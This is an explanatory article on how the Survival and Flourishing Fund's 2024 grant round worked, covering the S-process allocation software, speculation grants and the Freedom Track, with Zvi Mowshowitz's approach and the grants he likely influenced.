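# Zvi Mowshowitz as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024

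## How the 2024 round turned judgments into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a small organization that recommends grants to projects meant to help humanity survive and flourish over the long run. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and now gives heavily to work on the risk of human extinction from advanced AI or other catastrophes. For each funding round, SFF and Tallinn invite a panel of recommenders. Each recommender reads the applications and assigns numbers to how much good a donation to each would do, and these numbers determine where a share of the money goes. Zvi Mowshowitz, an American blogger who writes mainly about AI, was a recommender in 2021 and 2024.

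The numbers go into software called the S-process, short for "simulation process". Before any money moves, it shows the people involved what grants would result if Tallinn entrusted different amounts to different recommenders. Oliver Habryka, who built it in collaboration with SFF, says in the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he is proud of the work, though he thinks SFF has been too cautious about which grants it allows.

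### Getting into the round

Applicants had until the end of 1 July 2024 to submit three linked forms, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024). Two described the project, and the last requested a speculation grant. SFF required this request for the first time in 2024.

A speculation grant is an early grant that one person can approve without waiting for the panel. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, the scheme began in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and a combined budget of around $4 million. By February 2025 there were about 40 "speculators" with roughly $20 million, all of it from Tallinn. Mowshowitz was one of them. For the 2024 round, the speculators had until 17 July to pick applications. According to Mowshowitz's *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund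 2024 Round* (2024), an application that attracted at least $10,000 in speculation grants went through to the recommenders, and the applicant got the money straight away.

Speculators have a reason to choose well, because how much they can give next time depends on how the recommenders later value their grants. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* gives a hypothetical example. Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her $150,000. When the round closes, the software compares the value the recommenders put on that $50,000 with the value of the best single dollar anyone gave in the round. Suppose the $50,000 is worth as much as 33,000 of those best dollars. Tallinn then sets a total sum for topping up speculators' budgets. If that sum is three times the value of all the speculation grants, measured in the same way, Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 =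 $99,000 and her budget rises to $249,000. If the recommenders had thought little of the Beta Institute, she would have ended up with less than she started with.

The software leaves out Alice's own valuations if she is also a recommender. This precaution matters because four of the six recommenders who went public in 2024, including Mowshowitz, also appear on SFF's list of speculators from the following February.

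### The twelve recommenders

The 2024 panel had twelve recommenders in three tracks, each with its own budget. Six sat on the Main Track, which worked as earlier rounds had. SFF added a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track, with three recommenders each, because it worried that values claimed by one political side tend to get left out when a mixed panel looks for consensus. Applicants could flag their project for either new track, but any track could fund any eligible application.

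SFF keeps recommenders anonymous unless they choose otherwise. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six who did:

- Main Track: the blogger Scott Alexander; Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours; and Deger Turan, who heads the forecasting platform Metaculus
- Fairness Track: Irene Solaiman, who works on policy at the AI company Hugging Face
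- Freedom Track: Mowshowitz and the AI ethics researcher Nell Watson

The third member of Mowshowitz's track, the Freedom Track, is unknown. The published figures are broken down only by track, so each Freedom Track figure combines the choices of Mowshowitz, Watson and the third member.

Recommenders had to skim every application that had won a speculation grant. They could also look at applications that had not, and evidently at least one recommender did. Of the 80 entries in the published grants table, nine show no speculation grant, and eight of those received money from the Fairness Track, totaling $1.87 million of the $2.26 million that track recommended. The new speculation-grant filter therefore hardly determined where the Fairness Track's money went. Across past rounds, over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated had a speculation grant, according to the Survival and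 Flourishing Fund's announcement for 2026.

### Drawing the curves

Between July and the end of the round, each recommender read, made enquiries and attended three or four three-hour meetings with the rest of their track and a few organizers. Each recommender produced a curve for every applicant, which SFF calls a marginal value function. It shows how much good the recommender thinks the next dollar to an organization would do, given what the organization has already received. A recommender might decide that each dollar of the first $100,000 to a group is worth 8, each dollar of the next $200,000 is worth 3, and anything beyond that is worth nothing. In 2024 recommenders entered the curves in straight-line pieces, which made a judgment like this easier to express than it had been in 2021.

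Someone who works with the software described it more fully in a comment on *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*. Recommenders first rate their interest in looking into each proposal and declare any conflicts of interest, so that the others can vote on whether they should stand aside. The software then forces every curve to stay level or fall. This suits most charities, since the first hire usually matters more than the tenth, but it prevents a recommender from saying that a project is useless with $50,000 and superb with $300,000.

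The same comment describes a chart that traces money from the funder through each recommender to each organization, and a "disagreements matrix" that shows where recommenders differ most, to help them decide what to discuss. Until the last meeting, they could change their numbers after talking, rerun the simulation and check the results again.

### Taking turns

Tallinn also has curves, which show how much he values letting each recommender direct the next dollar. These curves determine how much money each recommender directs. The software then takes the recommenders in turn, giving $1,000 of each one's money to the organization that ranks highest on that recommender's own curves, given what it has received so far from anyone. It repeats this until all the money has been allocated.

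A constructed example shows how different this is from a vote. Three recommenders hold $100,000 each, and either of two projects, X and Y, could receive $300,000 without its value per dollar falling. Anna values X at 10, Ben and Carla value it at 0, and all three value Y at 6.

When they take turns, Anna gives $1,000 to X every time, because 10 is more than 6. Ben and Carla give to Y every time. X ends up with $100,000 and Y with $200,000.

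If a single recommender held all $300,000 and had the average of the three recommenders' values, X would score (10 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 3.3, and Y would score 6, so Y would get all the money.

Anna could fund X without persuading Ben or Carla. Their zeros mean only that X gets none of their money, whereas under averaging the same zeros would leave X unfunded. The whole panel approves of Y, but it still loses a third of the money. Mowshowitz therefore advises applicants that what mostly matters is "finding a champion or champions that value you highly."

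The drawback of taking turns is that, by the panel's own average scores, the $100,000 that went to X bought a value of about 3.3 per dollar when it could have bought 6. Taking turns makes sense if one thinks that averages are a bad guide to unusual projects, that the person who has seen something in X may well be right, and that a committee that needs everyone's assent will fund whatever nobody minds. SFF plainly takes this view, writing that the system favours things that at least one recommender is excited about and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion "in any sense".

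Larks, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded that the design gives evaluators less reason to misstate their views than other systems would. Some reason probably remains, because a recommender who is sure that a colleague will fund an applicant can still mark that applicant down and spend the money elsewhere.

A recommender's final grants can also look strange because someone else may already have funded their favourites. Suppose, in the same example, that X can absorb only $100,000 and Ben values it at 8. Anna and Ben each give X $50,000, then both move on to Y. The totals are still $100,000 for X and $200,000 for Y, but X now has two backers and Anna has put half of her budget into her second choice. If the three recommenders made up a track, its published figures would be the same in both cases, so nobody can work out Mowshowitz's ranking from the Freedom Track's grants.

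### The averaged recommender

SFF allocated a little of the money through a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated thirteenth panel member whose values were the equal-weighted average of the twelve real members' values. It had a budget and took turns allocating it, as the real members did.

Averaging, unlike taking turns, is affected by the scale of each recommender's numbers. If Anna multiplies all her numbers by a hundred, her own $100,000 still goes to the same places, since only her ordering matters. But in a plain average, her numbers would outweigh everyone else's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the next round's version as weighted so that each recommender has equal influence, which suggests some correction for scale. It is unclear from the 2024 wording whether the software already made one.

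Some entries in the grants table resemble Y. The recommendations for The Future Society ($97,000), Pour Demain ($70,000) and History Lab ($27,000) came entirely from the synthetic mean. By contrast, 36 of the 80 entries got money from exactly one track and nothing from the mean. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from a system built to reward lone champions, though some of those 36 may have had several supporters within the track.

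### What came out

In all, the process recommended $19.01 million, against an advance estimate of $5–15 million.

| | Recommenders | Advance estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $3–10 million | $11.78 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $1–3 million | $3.29 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $1–3 million | $2.26 million |
| Synthetic mean | simulated | none given | $1.69 million |

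Tallinn set each recommender's share separately, and SFF did not publish the shares. An even split of the Freedom Track's money would be about $1.1 million per recommender, which fits Mowshowitz's remark that on the order of $1 million depended on one recommender's decisions.

SFF also gives a larger total, $19.86 million, for what it expected to distribute. The gap comes from the earlier speculation grants, which the table shows in brackets beside each recommendation. SFF subtracted an organization's speculation grant from its recommendation and paid the rest. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, had a recommendation of $1,146,000 and a speculation grant of $50,000, so it was due another $1,096,000. If the speculation grant was larger than the recommendation, the organization kept it and got nothing more. A philosophy lab at the Australian National University, for example, had $480,000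 from speculators and a recommendation of only $32,000. In the table's seven such cases, the speculation grants exceed the recommendations by about $847,000 altogether, which accounts for the $0.85 million difference between the two totals.

Of the $19.01 million, $3.99 million had already gone out as speculation grants, leaving $15.02 million to pay. SFF had told applicants to expect payment three weeks to three months after the announcement. These totals exclude a separate $4.1 million round that SFF ran in 2024 with other recommenders. That round was on *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a way of building checks on AI use into computer chips.

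Tallinn could adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process had not endorsed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also used the curves to show other donors where money beyond his would have gone. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) reports simulations with an extra $5 million and an extra $10 million, in which the Center for AI Safety would have received a further $320,000 and $640,000 respectively.

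Recommenders could publicly object to a colleague's grant only by disendorsing it. SFF marks such a grant with an asterisk, or with more than one if several recommenders disendorse it. In 2024 only the Charter Cities Institute's grant was marked. It had two asterisks, and its $119,000 came entirely from the Freedom Track. SFF still listed the grant among its final recommendations. The asterisks don't show who objected or whether the objectors were on the Freedom Track.

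## Judging more than a hundred applications in too little time

When Mowshowitz first served as a recommender, in 2021, the panel had more money than it could comfortably give away, so a project mostly had to look better than nothing to at least one recommender. That year's call for applications, *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), estimated $8–12 million in grants and mentioned a relatively high acceptance rate. The six recommenders allocated $9.6 million. Mowshowitz thought that any one of them, given control of the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it. The software listed a dummy organization called "hold", which recommenders could fund to save money for later rounds.

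In 2024 Mowshowitz found "an embarrassment of riches". He puts the number of applications at more than twice the 2021 figure in one place and at several times that figure in another. Nearly every applicant wanted to grow, and the average quality was higher. He acknowledges that some of the improvement came from the new requirement for a speculation grant. A speculator would probably not have put $10,000 into one 2021 proposal, which was to take children in Flint, Michigan, fly fishing. But the requirement could only remove applications, so it doesn't explain why there were so many more good ones.

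### One reading for most

Recommenders had well over 100 applications to judge and no more time than in 2021. SFF told recommenders in 2026 to expect 30 hours of work. If it asked for the same in 2024, three three-hour meetings would have left 21 hours, or less than 13 minutes per application. Ten 45-minute phone calls would have reduced that to about eight minutes. Mowshowitz assumes that almost everyone worked far longer than they had agreed to, and says that even this wasn't nearly enough. He compares the job to blitz chess. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped only to a limited extent.

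He read most applications once, opened a few of the links and documents, and decided the project was unlikely to reach his bar. He still gave each one a considered score, because the synthetic mean recommender used everyone's scores. For more promising projects, he emailed people who might know about them, and for some he had a call, usually of 30–60 minutes. Even for these, he could seldom spend more than another 30–60 minutes outside the call and the group discussions.

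Mowshowitz found more than enough projects that quickly struck him as "shut up and take my money" to use up his whole budget. More work on a merely good project could therefore change his grants only if it moved the project into that top group. This is a sensible way to ration his time, but it misses any project whose merits take a long time to see. He apologizes to applicants who might have made the top group if he had investigated further.

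He was most confident when he had a single signal that was very hard to fake, such as someone he trusted working on the project or vouching for it, or a major accomplishment he could check, often personally.

### Insiders and outsiders

Half of those signals depend on whom the applicant knows. Mowshowitz asks whether this creates an insider-versus-outsider problem and answers, "Oh, hell yes." He tried to correct for it but doubts he did enough. He still urges outsiders to apply, since an application takes little effort relative to the funding it might bring in.

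He had seen insiders have the same advantage in 2021. They knew that the fund existed and what it liked, recommenders already had impressions of them, and familiar names made people comfortable. Most of that year's money went to groups that openly branded themselves as part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, although SFF has no formal tie to it. But being very close to a recommender could also hurt an applicant. The conflict-of-interest rules stopped Mowshowitz from funding Lightcone, the group behind the web forum LessWrong, and he believes this cost it a decent amount of money.

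The speculation-grant filter could help outsiders. Any one speculator can let an application through, so outsiders have more people they might persuade. The filter also removes weak applications, which leaves recommenders more time for the rest. And because speculators stake part of their future budgets, a grant from one of them gives recommenders some evidence about an applicant nobody on the panel has heard of.

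However, the speculators come from much the same circles as the recommenders. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and blogger, says Tallinn personally invited him, "along with a bunch of other nerds", and gave him $200,000 to distribute. And with a budget at stake, a speculator who finds a promising stranger has to wonder whether a hurried recommender will agree.

Recommenders can let in an application that has no speculation grant, and the Fairness Track's 2024 grants show that this can matter a great deal. But somebody on the panel has to notice the application first, which again favours people the panel knows. On balance, the filter probably helps outsiders who can interest one speculator, and Aaronson did use his blog to invite applications from strangers. It is another obstacle for those who have no way to reach any of the speculators. Finding out which group is larger would require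 comparing funded and rejected applicants by how well the panel knew them.

### Why it paid to ask for more

After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz published a list of ten things that would get an organization more money. The first was to apply at all, and the second was to ask for lots of money. Others were to tell a legible story about impact that fits what funders already recognize, and to avoid any obvious potential for harm. He stressed that he did not want applicants to behave this way, but he published the list partly because keeping the rules obscure would favour insiders, who already knew them.

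Asking for a large amount worked partly because of the software. In 2021 a recommender described each marginal value function with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the number of dollars that would be useful, and how much to bend the line between those two points, which was straight by default.

Take a constructed example in which an organization has already received x dollars and the next dollar is worth

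10(1 − x/L),

where L is the point at which more money stops being useful. Suppose the recommender's money runs out when values have fallen to 4. Setting the expression equal to 4 gives x = 0.6L. An applicant that asks for $100,000, and whose L the recommender sets accordingly, gets $60,000. One that asks for $500,000 gets $300,000, although the first dollar to each is worth exactly the same.

The modest applicant loses out even if the recommender wants it to have everything it asked for. To give it the full $100,000 with a straight line, the recommender would have to set L at about $167,000, and so claim that the applicant could use $67,000 more than it requested. An extremely bent line would also work, but Mowshowitz considered that a hack, and rather dishonest for anyone who took the inputs seriously.

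With the straight-line pieces used in 2024, a recommender could value every dollar up to $100,000 at 9 and every dollar beyond that at 0. At the same cutoff of 4, the organization would get $100,000 whether it asked for $100,000 or $500,000. Mowshowitz gives nearly this example, and says that under the old system, asking for $500,000 almost had to make the first $100,000 easier to get.

The new curves removed the mechanical advantage of asking for more, but a large request can still influence the person drawing the curve. In 2024 Mowshowitz saw many applications that asked for far more than the organization had ever spent and justified it with the kind of legible story he had described. He doesn't regret publishing the advice. It may not have caused much of this, since organizations trying to grow had their own reasons to ask for more.

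He went through the applications again to look at how much each applicant requested. He tried to reward modest requests, allowing for whether the applicant wanted full or partial funding, how long the money was meant to last, and whether the applicant planned to grow faster than is usually wise. Some organizations wanted more than a recommender's entire budget. If they could probably raise money elsewhere, he placed a low value on giving them large grants but still saw some value in a small one as a public endorsement. He guesses that asking for more is still right on the margin, though much less so than in 2021, and reports that it "definitely actively backfired with at least one recommender".

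### Pay, risk and time

Other recommenders worried that some salaries were too high. They argued that if two groups can do similar work for the price of one expensive group, a donor should fund the two. Mowshowitz worried more that pay and budgets were too low to attract the best people or let them work at full capacity, especially in AI, where they could earn far more at a company. His example is the pseudonymous writer Gwern, whose very frugal life became widely known through an interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*. Mowshowitz thinks the frugality had made Gwern much less productive, and support arrived quickly once people knew. The example is less useful for judging an unknown team that asks for high salaries than for judging someone with a long public record, and a recommender with 13 minutes is more likely to face the unknown team.

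He also thought that funders and charities took too few risks. In his view, much of the best work will probably fail but would matter enormously if it succeeded, such as abstract mathematics or a policy campaign that looks overmatched. Organizations have to justify themselves each time they ask for more money, which encourages them to pursue small, certain successes. A huge success brings them little extra money, because funders consider an organization "fully funded" once it has what it needs for its plans. One proposed remedy is retroactive funding, which pays people for work that has turned out well. Mowshowitz says there has been little enthusiasm for doing this on the scale required. It also wouldn't settle who pays for the years of work before the success.

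His view of timing had changed the most. In 2021 he was comfortable leaving money for later if the opportunities weren't good enough. By 2024 he thought that artificial general intelligence, and then AI well beyond human ability, could arrive "scarily soon". Even if they didn't, he expected that governments would soon settle much of their approach to regulating AI and that many technical choices would become hard to reverse. He therefore thought donors should discount future spending more heavily and give much more now.

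A dollar held back in 2021 could have gone to a much stronger field of applicants in 2024, so waiting had not obviously made the options worse. The case for spending in 2024 rather than waiting longer therefore depends on what would happen during the wait, and on whether grants made in 2024 could still affect it. Urgency is also hard to reconcile with giving each recommender so few hours, because grants made quickly get less checking.

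### Complaints from the 2026 round

The strain was worse by mid-2026, when a first-time recommender on that year's Main Track, identified in the comments only as Zach, published *SFF is very suboptimal*. He was grateful to the funders and thought the grants were moderately good, probably achieving more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. But he thought the process was bad for everyone involved.

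The required tasks alone took Mowshowitz much more than the promised 30 hours. One was to spend an hour glancing at some 150–200 applications and scoring his interest in each from 0 to 4, which left 18–24 seconds per application. He thinks he read no application in full, and says recommenders often relied on AI summaries. The software was clumsy and buggy, and sometimes deleted his changes.

Zach also thought that several recommenders' curves didn't reflect their views. One experienced colleague had entered curves that gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million, then changed some of them after Zach objected. A recommender commented that Zach might be referring to him and that the numbers had made more sense in context, but he endorsed the whole post. Zach thought the tools for dividing up the work were poor, and nobody was responsible for tracking applicants from year to year.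 Applicants filled in an exceptionally long form and waited five months for a decision.

Ethan, who heads SFC, the company that runs SFF's rounds, replied with several corrections. He said staff had chosen by hand the short application names that Zach found confusing and blamed on AI. Recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but form opinions on only 50, and they used the app to divide the proposals among themselves. The bug that made the skimming task impossible affected three proposals, and staff fixed it within a day of hearing about it. The edit log showed that one of Zach's notes had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost text. SFC did interview users, though more interviews would be valuable.

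Ethan added that applicants could skip the question about why they needed money quickly, and that speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May. A shorter form would bring in more careless applications, which would take attention away from careful ones. He conceded that SFC's software wasn't always as good as it should be.

The corrections mainly affect the claims about names and lost work. Ethan didn't dispute that the job took far more than 30 hours, or respond to the complaint about misused curves. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz, by then in his fourth round, calls Zach's specific criticisms valid but still views SFF positively overall. He had consistently spent more than the expected 30 hours, sometimes several times more. He still felt short of time in 2026, despite knowing the process and having already evaluated many of the applicants.

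Mowshowitz had already described the shortage of hours and the cursory reading of applications in his own accounts of 2021 and 2024. He had also raised the lack of groundwork, saying after 2021 that if he served again he would hire people to investigate every organization before the recommenders started. He too found it hard to divide the work in 2024, though he blamed the separation of his track from the others. In 2021 the problem with the curves was that the settings were too crude for what recommenders wanted to express, whereas Zach describes people misusing more flexible ones.

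Zach's account of the software failures, the reliance on AI summaries and the confusion over matching pledges is about 2026. In a matching pledge, a funder promises to match outside donations to an applicant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced these pledges only in 2025, and Zach suspected that several recommenders had left the settings at their defaults.

Zach wanted recommenders to pay more attention to whether another funder would cover a project anyway, particularly Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. But in 2024 Mowshowitz had tried to pay less attention than his colleagues did to who else had said yes or no, though he admits that "at some point, you care anyway".

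### What has changed since

Mowshowitz says the core of SFF's process has stayed the same since 2021, except for the preliminary screening of applications. The 2026 round kept the three tracks, and the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. Recommenders had better tools, including AI ones, some of which improved during the round. But more than 200 applications remained after the first screening, and Mowshowitz thought the process "was clearly breaking down".

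Zach had ended by hoping SFF's funders would move to a new S-process system that Oliver Habryka was about to launch. Habryka opened it that summer and described it in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). He expected funders to give about $20 million in the first round, including $10 million from Tallinn if others matched it. Applications closed on 23 August, and by mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided.

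The new platform drops several of the requirements that Mowshowitz and Zach complained about. Recommenders, which it calls evaluators, don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, and applicants don't need a speculation grant. The form has four required sections, and rounds run every three months. Habryka tells new evaluators to expect at least 40–50 hours of initial work and another 20–30 each quarter. They receive 2% of the money they direct, which would come to about $20,000 on the roughly $1 million that depended on each recommender in 2024.

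Mowshowitz joined as an evaluator and planned to ignore most applications outside his main interests, which should give him more time for the ones he reads. Outsiders may benefit less. Habryka's staff read and rate every application, but after that no evaluator has to open one from a stranger. Habryka chooses the evaluators himself, except for any a funder brings along.

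## What the Freedom Track was for and whom it funded

SFF asked the three Freedom Track recommenders to put more weight on freedom than earlier panels had, especially where AI might affect it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls a society free when individuals and groups can pursue their own aims "without fear of arbitrary interference from those holding the reins of power." It worries that AI makes authority much easier to exercise, and that governments, companies or others could use it to silence people and hoard resources. The track invited applications with three objectives:

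- protecting free speech in a meaningful form, given that people's attention is limited and nobody may ever hear what a person is free to say
- preserving other individual liberties, such as privacy, private property and freedom of association
- keeping the convention that separate territories govern themselves, so that humanity can try out different ways of regulating technology, provided each territory respects basic human rights and doesn't harm the others

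SFF believed that freedom and fairness look right-wing or left-wing only because of how politics is currently arranged. It wanted people who specifically hold each value to judge the applications, and it stressed that neither track was for supporting one political side in general. Taking turns helps an unusual application only if somebody on the panel likes it, and the new tracks made that more likely. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) repeats the same definition and reasoning.

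### Freedom now and freedom later

Mowshowitz found it hard to say which grants would promote freedom. Preventing human extinction comes before the track's other goals, because people have to be alive to be free. But the rest of the round already included work on extinction risk, so it was unclear what a separate track should add. He wondered whether some kinds of technical AI work lead to freer futures than others, and if so, which.

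Freedom now can also reduce freedom later, because letting people do as they like with a powerful technology may commit everyone to a path with fewer choices or help those who want to take away others' freedom. If nobody polices a danger today, the eventual policing may be much worse. Mowshowitz therefore thought that good, light regulation of AI could be very pro-freedom, because it would let governments respond carefully later instead of with brute force. SFF's definition of freedom allows for such regulation, since it rules out only arbitrary interference.

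Mowshowitz also asked whether being pro-freedom means winning the AI race with China, since he considers the Chinese Communist Party very bad for freedom. He didn't settle the question, but by his own reasoning, the answer would depend partly on whether racing makes a catastrophe, or a crackdown at home, more likely.

He chose Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, as the most pro-freedom thing of the previous five years. He doesn't explain why, but presumably it was because vaccines let people return to normal life. He clearly doesn't equate freedom with less government.

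At the track's first meeting, Mowshowitz asked how much the freedom aspect of an application should count, and was told it should count for something, but not to the exclusion of everything else. Few applications had a strong freedom argument. He considered every application and funded what he thought were the best causes, whether or not they had much to do with freedom. He also moved the explicitly freedom-focused ones substantially up his ranking, and checked that this changed where money went.

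Mowshowitz's main complaint was that the arrangement cut three recommenders off from the other nine, so he could discuss applications with only two others. Twelve people dividing 100 applications for closer reading would take about eight each, while three would take about 33 each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) needed separate reviewers to give freedom its own budget, but it's less clear why they had to deliberate separately. The 2025 round kept the tracks, but according to SFF, recommenders crossed between them so much that the distinction meant less.

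### What Mowshowitz wanted to fund

Most of Mowshowitz's priorities had little to do with freedom. His biggest priority was to give lower ratings to talent funnels, his term for programmes that recruit or train people for a field, and other "meta" work that supports a field instead of doing its main job. He thought the field was short of money and time, and he expected other recommenders to rate such programmes highly.

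*The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), Mowshowitz's guide for other donors, argues that many good organizations lacked money but there was no shortage of good people to work in them, so training more people would leave more of them looking for funding. He made an exception for leaders and managers, who he thought were scarce almost everywhere. He also accepted that developing talent often has good results, so others could reasonably disagree.

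As an SFF recommender, he ruled out all regranters, which take donations and pass them on to other groups. He already had more good applicants than he could fund, and saw no reason to expect a regranter to choose better. He thought a regranter could be a sensible choice for a small donor with little time.

He also gave higher priority to organizations that the rest of the field would find hard to fund. He gave lower priority to groups whose case any funder could understand, especially if they were trying to raise a lot. That affected most machine-learning research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He thought much of this work was good but expected other donors to see that too.

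Mowshowitz still supported work on agent foundations, though with less emphasis than in 2021. This is mathematical research on goal-directed reasoning, which its supporters hope will lead to AI that people can understand and direct. He expects the first human-level AI to be built around large language models, whose workings are very hard to inspect, and would prefer a design that mathematics could make safer. He doesn't expect enough progress to matter in the typical case, but few people work on the problem and success would be extremely valuable.

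This is hard to reconcile with his view that time was short, because slow research loses most of its value if powerful AI arrives first. He answered that he was unsure about both the timing and the route. He also worried about researchers "doing decision theory into the void", with nobody reading their papers or acting on them.

### Where the money went

The Freedom Track recommended money for 43 organizations. Its column combines the choices of Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and the anonymous third member, so it does not show Mowshowitz's own allocation, even if it fits his stated priorities.

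Sorting the recipients by the headings in his guide gives a rough test. The percentages are shares of each track's total.

| Heading in Mowshowitz's guide | Freedom Track | Main Track |
|---|---|---|
| Talent funnels | $139,000 (4%) | $1,291,000 (11%) |
| Regranters | $35,000 (1%) | $636,000 (5%) |
| Machine-learning alignment research | $41,000 (1%) | $1,487,000 (13%) |
| Mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations | $369,000 (11%) | $0 |

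All four rows fit what he said he wanted. He was also right that others would support talent funnels. The Main Track gave $639,000 to MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and $507,000 to the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI. The Freedom Track gave nothing to MATS and $3,000 to the Tarbell Fellowship.

The small figures are weaker evidence than the large ones. The zero for MATS could mean that nobody on the Freedom Track valued it much, or that the Main Track had already given it enough. But at least one of the three recommenders must have wanted to spend the $369,000 on mathematics. That money went to the Topos Institute, Eisenstat Research and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, none of which got anything from the other two tracks or the synthetic mean.

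Some grants don't fit well. Talos Network, which runs fellowships that place people in AI policy organizations, received $64,000. The Center for Law and AI Risk, which pays legal academics small stipends to move into AI safety, received $52,000. Mowshowitz classed both as talent funnels but liked the Center because universities already pay most of what these academics cost. He may well have made an exception for it.

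The Foresight Institute's $35,000 is harder to attribute to Mowshowitz. Its application was about the grants it makes to others, which he had decided not to fund. He also had a conflict of interest over Lightcone, which got $28,000. The other two recommenders were probably responsible for both sums.

Psychosecurity Ethics, a project to hold summits on civil liberties and psychological manipulation by AI, was one of the few recipients with an obvious connection to SFF's three objectives. It received $38,000. Mowshowitz was excited to help fund it because it was cheap and few people were thinking about these dangers. The project belongs to the European Responsible Artificial Intelligence Office, and Watson has been the office's president since 2022, according to a Lifeboat Foundation biography. If Watson stood aside, as SFF's conflict rules would normally require, the money came from Mowshowitz,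 the anonymous recommender or both.

### The largest grants

The five largest recommendations came to $1.25 million, or 38% of the track's money. The largest was $353,000 for Global Shield, which urges governments to prepare for global catastrophes. Mowshowitz's guide doesn't mention Global Shield or six other organizations the track funded. The seven received $817,000, about a quarter of the total. Mowshowitz left some groups out because they asked him to and others because he lacked time, so a group's omission doesn't mean he opposed it.

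The AI Futures Project got almost as much, $352,000 of its $505,000 total. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads this small group, which forecasts how AI will develop and runs tabletop exercises in which players act out a scenario. Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that, among the applications where he had no conflict of interest, this one made him think "shut up and take my money" most strongly.

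He had reached that view before he took part in one of the exercises, which made him more confident in it. He also wanted to reward Kokotajlo for leaving OpenAI and apparently giving up most of his net worth to keep the right to speak about the company. This led to others there regaining the same right. Mowshowitz wasn't sure he would have chosen to use that freedom for forecasting, but he wanted to support Kokotajlo's choice. The case also fits SFF's free-speech objective, though Mowshowitz doesn't make the connection.

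A commenter on the 2024 guide asked what anyone from OpenAI had revealed in the six months since the restrictions ended, besides the restrictions' existence. That is a fair question about the past act, but the grant was for forecasting, which doesn't depend on secrets. In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that, according to Mowshowitz, the US vice president read and took seriously. The Main Track gave the project $71,000 in 2024 and $1.53 million in 2025.

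Topos received $213,000. Mowshowitz is very confident that its mathematicians can turn donations into useful mathematics, but also that the work will probably amount to nothing. He supports it because the possible gain is large and the possible harm is small. He had funded Topos in 2021 and later regretted not giving it more. He blamed the size of that grant on the software's default curves and on Topos having asked for a reasonable amount.

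In the second half of 2023, when Mowshowitz was not on the panel, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $4,000 for Topos. The Freedom Track gave Topos $213,000 in 2024 and $211,000 in 2025, and he was on the track both times. Other members changed too, so this doesn't prove he caused the increase, but it is probably the best circumstantial evidence in the tables that he influenced a particular grant.

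AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research, which help write safety standards for AI, received $170,000. Mowshowitz says their work impressed another recommender with a background in standards. That was probably Watson, who has worked on standards for the engineering body IEEE, since Mowshowitz could discuss applications with only two colleagues.

Eric Drexler's MSEP Project got $165,000 to improve understanding of nanotechnology, partly through games. Mowshowitz also put it in the "shut up and take my money" class. Drexler wanted to release the technology openly, which is close to the problem of freedoms now creating dangers later. Mowshowitz thought openness was fine for now but might have to stop one day. He trusted that it would be obvious when to stop, which is a big assumption because the technology's dangers could spread once it is public.

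The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which looks for a mathematical basis for ethics, already had a $260,000 speculation grant, so the track's $53,000 added nothing. Mowshowitz had seen signs that the project was "rather bonkers", but people he trusted had strongly endorsed it. The Effective Institutions Project, which advises on AI governance, also gained nothing from its $145,000 recommendation because it already had $210,000 from speculators. Mowshowitz says it helped improve safety practices at a major AI company, but he had to keep the details confidential, so other funders would find its record hard to check.

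### METR and MIRI

Mowshowitz's best example of an excellent group that didn't need his money was Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Even people outside the usual circle of donors knew its work was good, and its budget was quickly outgrowing SFF's. He wanted to save his money for groups that would struggle to replace it. The Freedom Track gave METR $2,000 out of a total recommendation of $204,000.

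METR was easy to fund, and by the time Mowshowitz published his guide, it had raised major funding elsewhere and needed no more. But a year later it was looking for money again, and the Freedom Track recommended $265,000 for it.

His other example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, closed its agent foundations team and turned mainly to campaigning for an international agreement to halt AI progress. Mowshowitz wanted donors to support whatever MIRI's staff thought best, even where he disagreed. But MIRI needed more than his whole budget, and he thought other funders could easily see the case for it.

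MIRI's entire recommendation in this round was $54,000 from the Freedom Track, and $40,000 of that had already arrived as a speculation grant. Eisenstat Research, which supports mathematical research at MIRI by Sam Eisenstat and a colleague, got $103,000. The other recommenders may have disliked MIRI's new strategy, or they may have assumed that someone else would fund it. If enough funders assume this, a group they would all readily fund can end up with very little.

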